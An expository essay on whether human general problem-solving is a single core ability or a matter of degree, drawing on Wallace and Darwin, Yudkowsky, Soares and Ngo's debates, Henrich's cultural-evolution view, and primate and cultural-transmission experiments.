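# From Stone Tools to Nuclear Plants: Is General Problem-Solving a Threshold or a Matter of Degree?

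## The argument from stone tools to reactors, and what its terms mean

General problem-solving is the ability to learn to solve problems in many unrelated fields, including fields that nothing in the learner's history prepared it for. Humans are the standard example. Their brains evolved while their ancestors made tools, looked for food and dealt with one another. Natural selection did not favor a talent for reactor physics during that period, and nobody built a reactor until 1942. Yet engineers with the same kind of inherited brain now design nuclear plants that keep a chain reaction steady for months, and predict how steel will behave after decades of neutron bombardment.

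The puzzle also comes up with other examples. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a handbook chapter, opens with people talking across the globe on devices made from substances not found in nature. *The brain's versatile toolbox* uses the examples of walking on the moon and playing chess. The difficulty is the same, since foragers had no occasion to do astrophysics and would not have had more children by doing it.

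Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. Some writers conclude that one general ability serves every domain, and that an AI system could go from skill in a few fields to skill in most, as humans did. Others attribute human achievements mostly to cultural accumulation, in which generations build up knowledge and tools that no individual could invent alone. Still others regard the mind as a collection of specialised abilities and its generality as a matter of degree.

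### The argument in five steps

1. Natural selection acted on the human brain through toolmaking, foraging and social life.
2. People with the same kind of brain later mastered engineering that had no connection with those activities.
3. Too little time passed in between for selection to build new brain parts for engineering.
4. So the ability that selection favoured was general, and engineering fell within its reach.
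5. So an AI system that learned to solve problems in some domains could come to solve them in others.

Only the first three steps are claims about the past. The fourth is an inference from them, and the fifth applies that inference to machines.

Biologists say a trait was "selected for" if it spread because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A novel domain is a field of problems that played no part in the selection or training that shaped a mind. Narrow ability is skill confined to the domain for which a system was built, trained or selected. For example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could not play checkers. Generality is the range of domains in which a mind can learn to solve problems, regardless of how much it already knows. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* says that generality in this sense "admits of degrees". This online supplement accompanies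 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend a strong form of the five-step argument.

Step 1 has indirect support from archaeology. The oldest widely known stone tools, simple flakes, date from about 2.6 million years ago. The finely shaped hand axes of half a million years ago are much harder to make, as Dietrich Stout describes in *Tales of a Stone Age Neuroscientist* (2016). Stout studies the evolution of the mind by learning to make stone tools and scanning toolmakers' brains, and he judged his own first hand axe poor compared with those *Homo heidelbergensis* left at Boxgrove in southern England. A fine axe is good evidence of a skilled maker, but weaker evidence that skilled makers raised more children, which is what step 1 requires.

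The word "people" in step 2 is a problem, because no one person could design a nuclear plant from scratch. If the knowledge belongs to a community and its libraries, the step gives less support to the claim that each person has a general ability. Bakshi (2026) makes this point in *What General Intelligence Requires*, arguing that several of the conditions for general intelligence are collective, including institutions and the transmission of knowledge between generations.

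Step 4 has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is the hypothesis of a common core, a single set of mental operations that does most of the problem-solving in very different domains. On the weak form, selection favoured a number of separate abilities that together happen to work on a wide range of new problems. Both forms are compatible with steps 1 to 3, but they have quite different implications for AI. Finding a common core would give a builder many abilities at once, whereas separate abilities would have to be added one at a time.

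Step 5 generalizes from a single case. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, as Bakshi points out, and from one case we cannot tell which features any general intelligence must have and which are accidents of being human. Bakshi goes further and denies that greater scale alone could ever produce artificial general intelligence, but bases this on conceptual analysis, not experiments. The analogy is also weaker for large language models because they learn from enormous collections of human writing that already cover reactor engineering, so reactor design is not new to them as it was to the descendants of flint-knappers. A closer parallel would be a system that mastered a field absent from its training data.

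### Architecture, size and learned content

Step 3 is a claim about the parts of the brain, not the whole brain, so architecture needs to be separated from size and learned content. The architecture of a brain or an AI system is its fixed plan, which covers what parts it has, how they connect and what kind of processing each performs. Size is the scale at which that plan is built. Learned content is what the system has acquired through experience, such as a language or the theory of neutron diffusion. In an AI system, the architecture is the layout of the network, the size is usually the number of adjustable values in it, and the learned content is what training sets those values to. Engineers can build the same architecture at many sizes and train each copy on different material.

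*The Emergence of Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, reports that the human cortex (the wrinkled outer layer of the brain) would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, while a chimpanzee's would cover one. It argues that size is only part of the explanation for human intelligence, and proposes that some specialisation also improved, perhaps one that serves language, the planning of hand movements, music and dance together. If humans became general problem-solvers by enlarging an old brain design, larger versions of existing AI systems might become general too. If a new design was necessary, somebody has to discover its counterpart for AI.

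In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) used "architecture" more broadly, to cover all the evolved programs of the brain, including a great many special-purpose "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". On this reading, step 3 is weaker. It rules out new programs for engineering, but people could still have learned to put old special-purpose programs to new uses. The general ability in step 4 would then be a loose name for those old programs.

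### Two transitions, often run together

The history leading from apes to engineers has two periods, one about a hundred times as long as the other. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, and brain size in the human line has roughly tripled since then. At twenty-five years per generation, that is nearly 300,000 generations, which is ample time for selection to change the brain's size, its architecture or both.

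The second stretch runs from Stone Age *Homo sapiens* to the engineer. *The brain's versatile toolbox* dates the brain's modern form and size to between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, while farming, cities and writing all belong to the last 10,000 years. Fifty thousand years is 2,000 generations, and ten thousand is 400. The last stretch, from the first reactor to the present, is three or four generations. Selection can have some effect over thousands of years. Darwin knew of work on Swiss wild mammals whose teeth, and probably general size, had changed slightly since the Neolithic. But that is a much smaller change than a new organ of thought, and designing reactors did not give people more descendants.

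Step 3 is about this second transition only. When people talk about a jump in intelligence, they usually mean the first. They point out that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with broadly similar brains, yet only one of the two species has been to the moon. This comparison combines the two transitions, because it sets a chimpanzee beside an astronaut. The gap between a chimpanzee and a forager of 50,000 years ago is still wide, but it consists of things like language, fire and better tools. Rockets came later, built by people whose brains had changed little or not at all since then.

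Scientific American dated a "creative explosion" to about 50,000 years ago, when people who had long looked like modern humans began to act like them. If a late change in the brain caused it, that change belongs at the end of the first transition, but it would still have come tens of thousands of years too early to be an adaptation to engineering.

### Wallace's puzzle and Darwin's reply

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised the problem. In 1864 he had argued that human intelligence and social instincts benefited the community from the start and so were subject to selection like any other trait. He changed his mind in the *Quarterly Review* in April 1869 and made his full case in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* in 1870.

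Wallace started from the rule that natural selection improves an organ only as far as the improvement helps its possessor at the time, and cannot prepare for the future. An organ far better than its possessor needed would therefore be a sign of some other cause. If the organ later became indispensable, one would naturally infer foresight, like that of a breeder working towards a plant that does not yet exist.

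Wallace thought early people had larger brains than they needed. In his figures, the gorilla's brain measured about 30 cubic inches, and the averages for human populations ranged from 77 to 94. A Stone Age skull from a Swiss lake dwelling matched that of a Swiss youth of his own day. He guessed that a trained mathematician had more than a thousand times the mathematical skill of a member of a tribe that counted only to five, though their brains might differ by no more than six to five. He concluded that the mathematical capacity must be latent in both. A brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for the life early people led, so the rest looked "prepared in advance". He inferred that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man".

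Much of this is Victorian racial prejudice. Wallace ranked peoples by skull size and described foragers as showing hardly more forethought than wolves or foxes. His whole argument depends on the second claim, because the surplus exists only if the foragers' needs were small. The observation that people from societies without mathematics can learn it still holds, and it counts against the prejudice.

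Darwin was uneasy about Wallace's article before he read it. On 27 March 1869 he wrote to Wallace, hoping that his friend had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning natural selection. On 14 April he wrote that he differed "grievously" from Wallace and could see no need for an additional cause in the case of man. Wallace admitted in his reply of 18 April that a few years earlier he would have found his own opinions just as wild. Darwin was still groaning "over Man" in January 1870.

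Darwin gave his considered answer in 1871, in *The Descent of Man*. He argued mainly that early people needed considerable intelligence. They invented weapons, traps and canoes, and they discovered fire, which made tough roots digestible and poisonous ones harmless. Darwin attributed these achievements to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. He thought the shrewdest individuals, with the best weapons and traps, would raise the most children. He also gave copying a part in the growth of intellect. Others in the tribe would copy a good invention out of self-interest, the tribe would grow, and a larger tribe would be more likely to produce further inventors.

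Darwin suggested that powers for which early people had no use, such as abstraction, may be "incidental results" of other highly advanced faculties, if they are peculiar to humans at all. He thought those faculties came mainly from the continued use of a developed language. He made a similar argument about the body. In his view, selection for throwing stones accurately or chipping flint produced a hand and arm that could, with practice, make almost anything a civilised person can make, as far as mechanical skill goes.

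The American philosopher Chauncey Wright also answered Wallace in an 1870 essay, *Limits of Natural Selection*. Wright remarked that even slight proficiency in language may take more brain power than the greatest proficiency in anything else, and Darwin borrowed the remark for a later edition of *The Descent of Man*. If so, anyone who can talk already has most of the brain power that mathematics requires, and the surplus Wallace described is smaller than he claimed.

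In a letter of 27 January 1871, Wallace accepted that humans had evolved from a lower form but called the chapters on man "not as yet altogether convincing" on his "special heresy". In his published review, as summarised in SciPer's *Review of The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex*, he still maintained that the brain's capacities were too great to be explained by a struggle for existence among an isolated group of apes.

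Darwin had a much stronger case about the needs of early people. Wallace's rule also has a gap, because it limits what selection will build but implies little about what else the finished organ can do. But Darwin offered the incidental results only as a possibility, and he did not explain why faculties good for trapping animals should extend to geometry. Step 4 of the modern argument is the same suggestion, held with more confidence.

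### Three senses of "threshold"

A threshold in consequences is a level of ability at which a small further gain greatly changes what can be done. For example, a swimmer who can manage only ninety metres cannot cross a river a hundred metres wide. A little more training would get the swimmer across, even with the same stroke and only a modest gain in speed.

Writers also use "threshold" for a change in mechanism, when a new part or operation starts to work. A child who stops counting on fingers and learns to add in columns has crossed one, and may be slower at small sums for a while. Finally, the word can mean a sudden rise in measured ability, and the size of that rise depends on the scale. Wallace cited Francis Galton's report that the top mathematics students at Cambridge often got more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list, and examiners thought even this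 understated the difference. Their scores would have been much closer together on an easier test.

Reactors and moon rockets are evidence of an enormous change in consequences during the second transition, but if step 3 is right, no new brain part caused that change. They therefore cannot by themselves establish a threshold in the mechanism during the first transition. Darwin accepted both continuity in mind and large consequences. He held that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, though immense, was "one of degree and not of kind", and he also called man, even in the rudest state then known, the most dominant animal that had ever appeared on the earth.

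## The view that one general ability serves every domain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They believe humans became able to do almost everything by getting better at something that almost everything requires. Darwin suggested a similar idea as a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is by far the best explanation of what humans have achieved, and they expect it to apply to machines too.

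Yudkowsky prefers to start from what anyone can see. In MIRI's 2018 *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, the transcript of a podcast with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, he compared intelligence to fire. He said a wise person trying to define fire a few centuries ago would have pointed at the hot orange stuff that spreads along wood and left out phlogiston, the substance chemists then thought burning things gave off. For intelligence, he pointed to the fact that humans go to the moon and mice do not. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure.

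### The inference from many advantages

The argument begins by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans are better at building ships, forging metal, fighting with spears, proving theorems and many other things. If these skills had no common basis, each advantage would need its own explanation.

The human brain has a visual cortex, which processes what the eyes take in, and a cerebellar cortex, the outer layer of a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, but it has no "Car Design Cortex". Since people design cars with parts of the brain that existed before cars, Yudkowsky concludes that car design breaks down into subproblems that also occur in much older activities, and that human brains are better than chimpanzee brains at those subproblems. He made the point about the missing cortex in 2008 to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate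 training for many domains. Yudkowsky recalled it in 2021 in a series of written debates with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who accepted part of the case and questioned the rest.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is less specific than the phrase "common core" suggests. He thinks the human advantage may consist of some new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, a larger brain and other resources, and that nobody knows how many of these there are. He insists only that they help with subproblems that recur across domains.

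This general ability differs from the one that intelligence tests measure. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and they summarise the pattern with a single factor called *g*. That factor describes differences among people, whereas Yudkowsky is asking about the difference between people and chimpanzees. He remarks that someone trying to build the first aircraft should ask how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from measuring which pigeons fly slightly better than others.

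It is much less clear what the shared subproblems are. Yudkowsky comes closest to naming them when he describes a kind of search. A mind considers possible actions *x*, predicts the result *f*(*x*) of each, and looks for one with a high score *u*(*f*(*x*)). For a toolmaker, *x* is a sequence of blows, *f* predicts the shape they will leave, and *u* rates the cutting edge. For a reactor designer, *x* is a layout of fuel, coolant and control rods, *f* predicts how the chain reaction will behave, and *u* weighs power output against cost and danger.

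The description fits both jobs, but it also fits Deep Blue, which searched through chess moves, scored the resulting positions, and could do nothing else. So what makes a mind general must be how it arrives at *f* and *u* in an unfamiliar domain. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2018, when he called learning the key to generality, but he has not managed to explain how that learning works. He told Ngo that he had had little luck conveying what the domains have in common, and that people might need to work through exercises he did not know how to write.

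In a conversation with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, Ngo suggested that humans pursue goals successfully in new surroundings only because they can reflect on their own thinking, or because the new surroundings strongly resemble the old. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that the brain is large but the structure that makes it work is simple, and that a simple pattern can carry over even where the resemblance is weak.

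Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky's underlying theory, that capable minds weigh outcomes by how much they want them and how likely they are, had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered mostly with facts already known, such as that creatures which evolved to run around the savanna also went to the moon. He argued that there are only two major cases to learn from, natural selection and humans, so we have to judge a theory by how well it explains them. Ngo replied that very clever people have often overrated theories that fitted old data very well. The idea of a common core was also proposed after the event, by people who knew about the moon landing, which is a reason to hold it less firmly but not to drop it.

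### What ignorance hides

Yudkowsky expects most people to resist the conclusion because they cannot see the work that different tasks share. He imagines an ancient Greek who has never heard of the cerebellum. To the Greek, a ship's captain and a smith do entirely different work, and skill with a spear does not bring skill with a sword and shield. Somebody who knows a little neuroscience can see an overlap. All four tasks involve long actions made up of shorter practised ones, which may be work for the cerebral cortex, and movements that the body corrects as it makes them, which may be work for the cerebellum. If humans have larger or better versions of both structures than chimpanzees, they will be better at all four tasks. Yudkowsky calls the example hugely oversimplified, but uses it to show how an overlap could exist without anyone noticing.

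Yudkowsky concludes that a consistent estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold after learning more, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone thinks two skills share 30 per cent of their mental work, but expects that a full account of the brain would put the figure at either 50 or 70 per cent, with equal chances. The average is 60, so that person should already say 60. Yudkowsky thinks that ignorance about the mind consistently makes people underestimate such overlap. He told Ngo that if Ngo knew how humans reuse their reasoning about hand axes and other people to prove theorems, he would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could extend to hand axes and people.

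Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people tend to lump human abilities together as one thing as long as nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example that counted against his own view. Someone who did not know about the visual and auditory parts of the brain would be much more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a 2022 forum post by DragonGod, gives a further example, from neurology. Damage to a particular region of an adult's visual cortex can leave the person able to tell objects apart but not faces. In a very rare opposite condition, people recognise faces but not objects. The Greek who underestimated how much the spear and the sword have in common would probably have overestimated how much recognising a face has in common with recognising a chair. The rule about averages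 is sound, but because surprises occur in both directions, nobody can say beforehand which way it should move the estimate. The argument from ignorance therefore adds little, and the case for a common core has to rest on the human record.

### Red cars and blue cars

The important question for anyone building machines is how much extra work it takes to add another skill. Yudkowsky gives an example in which it takes almost none. A system trained to drive red cars could also drive blue cars, perhaps after slight alterations, even if it had no training on them. Steering, braking and judging distance don't depend on a car's color, so training on red cars produces nearly the same patterns as training on blue ones. A builder who wanted a system that could not drive blue cars would have to add something to prevent it.

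The example of the two cars is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for skills that are less alike. Yudkowsky concedes that some skills take no general ability. Tic-tac-toe doesn't, and neither did beating the best humans at Go, though some people had seriously predicted that it would. He also told Ngo that a "shallow" system might prove a theorem mildly beyond human reach by combining a vast memory for patterns with a very deep search, without ever abstracting mathematics as deeply as humans do. So a machine may not need general ability to do something that humans use theirs to do. But Yudkowsky claims that most skills worth having, including engineering, are closer to the two cars than to tic-tac-toe.

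In a comment on a 2022 post by Soares, Ngo questioned that distance with an analogy to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level. Before the industrial revolution, someone might have argued from this that people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The conclusion is false because making even a little matter takes a great deal of energy. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant would need about 25 hours of its entire output to make a single gram. Ngo was asking whether scientific skill and the coherent pursuit of goals would arrive together in AI, but the point applies to any two abilities. Even if they draw on a common operation, getting from one to the other may take a great deal of work.

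### Rocket engineers and the attractor well

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares compares human evolution to AI training. Humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for skill at rocket engineering. Engineers learned from failed rockets, and that learning took place in their heads and institutions. Soares expects that an AI system could likewise master physics or bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He worries more that its good behaviour would not spread to new domains as readily as its abilities.

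Soares also gave a reason why such an ability should arise at all. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logic underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about sharing out bags of apples. He calls this an attractor well, like a hollow in the ground where balls released from many points all roll to the same bottom. He thinks natural selection stumbled into general intelligence partly because of this pull, and that AI systems will eventually be subject to it too. In his view, humans have not rolled very far down, but they have gone far enough to surpass chimpanzees in an enormous variety of skills.

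If so many paths lead to general reasoning, it is odd that only one living species builds rockets, since animals have faced varied demands for hundreds of millions of years. Soares could reply that large brains need a lot of energy and grow slowly, which would keep most species from developing general reasoning. But then the special circumstances that let humans develop it would explain much of their success, and an AI system might not share those circumstances.

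Soares cites as evidence of a jump that humans with machines far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Those records date from the last few centuries, so, like reactors, they are weak evidence of how the brain changed between apes and early foragers. Soares lists the objection that culture gave humans their lead, but he only summarises his own position and leaves the reply for another occasion.

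### A map or a stock of routes

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map until she knows it. Alice may be faster on her own routes. Beth has to plan, but she can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and even work out a street layout for another town. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some learning is more like Beth's, and that it gives a mind "gears" which it can reuse in many settings. Similarly, a nuclear plant operator who can work out where the heat is going has a better chance of handling a combination of faults that no manual lists than one who has memorised the right response to each alarm.

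Beth's map, however, covers only one town and will not help her cook. The ability to make maps would carry over to other fields, but neither author can say how that ability works. They acknowledge that no mature formal theory of generality exists and that they cannot yet quantify it.

DragonGod calls general intelligence compact if some efficient procedures can handle the range of real-world problems and are not themselves combinations of many narrow ones. The alternative is an ensemble, a large collection of narrow skills with some method of choosing and combining them. If a mind with a compact core became better at prediction in one field, it would become better at it in many, whereas a mind made of an ensemble would usually have to learn each field separately.

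Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general core takes 100 units of effort to build and 1 more for each domain it covers, while an ensemble takes 10 units for each domain because each needs its own skill. The ensemble then takes less effort for up to eleven domains. At a hundred domains it takes 1,000 units, against 200 for the core. Selection could therefore have favoured an ensemble in a creature that faced only a few kinds of problem.

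DragonGod thinks the human brain looks more like an ensemble, and cites research on infants as well as the neurological cases. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. DragonGod takes this as evidence against a fully general procedure even within face recognition. But a general learner could develop the same way, since it will acquire narrow skills if it encounters only a narrow range of things. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille, and DragonGod concedes that this suggests flexibility. Perception is also much older than abstract reasoning, so natural selection has had far longer to build specialized machinery for it.

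The definition of an ensemble also has a loophole. DragonGod allows that an ensemble might generate new narrow skills when it meets a new domain, but a procedure that could produce a good specialist for any domain would itself be a general ability. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, did this on a small scale. As Yudkowsky explained to Harris, its developers had one system learn Go, then reran it to learn chess. Each run produced a specialist, but the learning procedure was general.

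Humans resemble AlphaZero's learning procedure more than they resemble the driver of red cars. Studying reactor physics for years does not teach anyone surgery, although the same student could have learned either. The human record is therefore much better evidence for a general way of learning than for a single skill that works everywhere. Ngo argued that evolution produced learners partly because genes pass on so little knowledge of the world that each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Without this "genomic bottleneck", he said, humans would have been much worse at novel tasks. Yudkowsky agreed. One commenter doubted that the genome is short of room, since most of it is junk, and another answered that useful genes still need constant selection to weed out copying errors. If Ngo is right, the bottleneck is one way that neural network training differs from human evolution.

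### A spectrum, a jump or a switch

People who believe in a common core disagree about how sharply it divides one mind from another. Yudkowsky told Harris that generality is "theoretically a spectrum" but that there seems to have been "a very sharp jump" between chimpanzees and humans. The book site describes it as a matter of degree. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast* (2023), he added that humans are not fully general, since they would otherwise be as good at programming as they are at running and throwing. He attributed the reach of human minds to regularities in the universe. Steel that is hard on Earth may well be hard on the moon, so a mind that relies on such regularities can build a rocket for a place its ancestors never saw. He imagined a more general mind that could reprogram itself whenever it met something unfamiliar.

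Thane Ruthenis took a harder line the same year in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that general intelligence "is binary", so a system either has it or lacks it. Ruthenis presented this as the belief behind a group of views that Yudkowsky and Soares share, but warned that they might not accept the framing. Yudkowsky's talk of a spectrum suggests that he would not.

The main support for the binary claim is an analogy with computers. A computing system is Turing-complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. This standard is all-or-nothing, and quite simple systems meet it. Ruthenis argues that human thought is universal in the same way, because people can model any mathematical object. They cope with complexity by treating many parts as one, as when a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and they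 can use pen and paper when working memory runs out. Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent would need this ability, because the world is too large to fit inside a mind and nobody knows in advance what the next useful abstraction will look like.

Turing-completeness explains little of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee. Given enough time and memory, a very simple machine could in principle simulate a power station, yet it could not learn reactor physics from a textbook. The engineer's advantage is in what a brain of limited size can learn in one lifetime, and limits on time and memory vary by degree.

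Ruthenis also allows that a system may not be able to make full use of its general ability at first. Its core might have few resources, and older habits might override it most of the time. Ruthenis notes that *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for thousands of years after reaching modern brain size. If the mechanism can appear well before its consequences, the claim that generality is binary fits a slow human history but becomes harder to test. Researchers could not tell from behaviour when the core arrived, or whether it arrived all at once.

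### Would size, language or culture do as well?

Psychologists have good evidence for Yudkowsky's starting observation. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reviewed comparisons between humans and other primates. It found human advantages in language and reasoning, and also in basic memory for objects and sequences, how long memories last, self-control and speed of learning. According to *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, a summary from Cantlon's university, Carnegie Mellon, people did better in virtually all of the simple tasks. One of the studies used a puzzle box with up to three stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only human children, aged three and four, copied the three-stage one.

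Cantlon and Piantadosi reject the idea that one special gift, such as grammar or insight into other minds, made humans what they are. Researchers tend to propose a gift from their own field, and a gift for grammar would do little for toolmaking. They also reject a collection of separate gifts, because a theory that can add a new gift for every new skill predicts very little. They agree with Yudkowsky on both points, but they credit greater capacity, meaning the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts.

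Greater capacity could improve many separate human abilities at once without those abilities sharing operations. A computer with twice the memory may run both a spreadsheet and a photo editor better, even if the two programs have little code in common. Yudkowsky could accept this, since a bigger brain is on his own list of possible changes, but the breadth of the human advantage would then no longer be evidence that car design and spear fighting involve the same mental work. Cantlon and Piantadosi also hold to strict continuity between humans and other primates, which rules out the new mechanism that Ruthenis proposes.

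Even those who think the mind is highly specialised expect abilities to rise together. They reason, according to Stout and Hecht (2017), that the capacity for culture brings such large benefits that even small first steps set up a feedback in which culture and brains drive each other's development, leading to coordinated improvement in many domains. Some evolutionary psychologists favour something like a common core. According to Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS*, a newer school proposes a common set of computations for making tools, reading other minds and imitating people, instead of special-purpose mechanisms. Both schools would expect a broad human advantage.

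Language could also produce a broad advantage. The facility for speech and hand movements that Scientific American proposed would be a single change with several benefits. Language also lets people teach one another. Someone who can follow an explanation can learn metalworking from a smith and reactor physics from a physicist, so language helps in every field that somebody already understands, even if those fields require quite different mental work.

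The lack of a Car Design Cortex in the human brain barely helps us choose between these explanations. One commenter on the 2021 debate asked whether we could have observed anything else. Humans did not evolve to prove theorems, so no human brain would contain a region that evolved for it, and anyone who proves theorems must be using parts that evolved for something else. This holds whether general ability comes from an ensemble or a compact core. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each, and here both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly move.

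The fact that people succeeded at theorems and reactors at all is stronger evidence for a common core, because separate abilities for throwing, tracking prey and outwitting rivals might have been useless for geometry. If a common core made success in novel domains four times as likely as an ensemble of separate abilities did, someone who started at even odds should move to four to one in favour of the core. Nobody knows the true ratio, though, and it is lower if people can reshape a novel domain to suit the abilities they already have. Mathematicians, for example, draw diagrams so that they can use their eyes on an algebra problem, and reactor designers plot the neutron population as a curve.

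People rarely invent such aids for themselves. A fair test of human and chimpanzee brains would therefore need a person who had inherited no knowledge from earlier generations, and problems new to both the person and the chimpanzee.

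## The view that accumulated culture does most of the work

Raising a child outside every human culture could test what the brain can do by itself, but it would be unethical. Some researchers think the result would be evidence against a powerful general ability. MacLean (2016) quotes a prediction that such a person's skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much".

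Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, has made the best-known case for a view of this kind, notably in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He holds that individual humans are rather poor at solving problems, and that the species does well because each generation inherits a stock of solutions, keeps the ones that work best and adds a few. On this view, someone who designs a reactor owes most of the achievement to inherited solutions.

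### Starving explorers and poisonous roots

Henrich points to European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, and many of whom starved. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), he described an expedition in Australia that lost its camels. The camels thrived on their own, and feral camels still roam the centre of the continent. A camel can smell water a mile away, and its digestive system breaks down plant poisons. Humans have lost many such abilities and now depend on what other people teach them about food.

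The explorers are an imperfect test. They had inherited a great deal of knowledge, though little of it concerned local seeds. A starving party also has only weeks to learn and cannot survive many mistakes. The foragers' ancestors were once newcomers too, and they learned enough to stay. Still, the deaths are good evidence that a modern human brain cannot quickly make up for missing local knowledge, whatever general ability it has.

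Bitter cassava, a South American root crop that contains cyanide, shows how such knowledge can grow without anybody understanding it. Rinsing removes some of the bitterness, so a sensible cook might stop there, but the remaining cyanide slowly builds up in the body. South American farmers developed a process of about ten steps that makes the root safe. When cassava reached Africa, people at first ate it without the full treatment, and many suffered goitre and cyanide poisoning.

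Henrich argues that nobody had to work out the chemistry. If one household happens to treat its cassava more thoroughly than its neighbours do, its members will be healthier and raise more children. People tend to copy successful families in many ways, including their recipes, so the safer recipe spreads. The process resembles natural selection and can be just as slow when the benefit is small.

Henrich also mentions research in which Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Rob Boyd asked Hadza men, who are foragers in Tanzania, how their bows worked. The men understood some of the mechanics from using the bows, but could not say what would happen with a different wood, because they had never tried one.

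The five-step argument infers an impressive mind from an impressive product, and the cassava example weakens that inference. Reactors are a harder case for Henrich's view, because their designers have to predict a chain reaction before they start one and cannot wait to learn the safest method from generations of badly run reactors.

### Toddlers against apes

If humans are mainly specialists in learning from one another, small children should show it before they start school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as following a hidden reward when its container moved, and others were social, such as working out what someone was trying to do or learning a trick by watching. Each participant spent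 three to five hours on the tests, over several days.

Share of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

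If the children had greater general ability, they should have done better on both kinds of task, but they only matched the chimpanzees on the physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use those skills to acquire their other abilities.

However, the average score on the physical tasks hides differences that cancel out. The children did much worse than the chimpanzees with the stick, but better at inferring an unseen cause from a noise or a shape. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. That ability would help people build reactors as well as converse, and it looks more like a common core than a gift for imitation.

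Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead of them. Part of the human advantage in physical reasoning may mature later, at about the time children start school, which would make it hard to separate from the effects of schooling. Either maturation or schooling could produce the broad human advantage that Cantlon and Piantadosi found.

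### A wheel that improved by itself

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a technology could improve without its makers understanding it any better. Their test used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track and had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can help it start faster, so the fastest design balances the two effects.

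French university students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and saw the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement. The students also took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would go faster. The average score was 4.60 for the first person in a chain and 4.47 for the fifth.

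In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories covered only one of the two effects or neither, and a student who inherited a theory about one effect came to understand that effect better and the other worse.

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues suspected that the test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* notes that each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often would have lost marks for choosing it. Osiurak's team built a copy of the wheel, wrote a new 24-question test without that option, and added a control group that never saw the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

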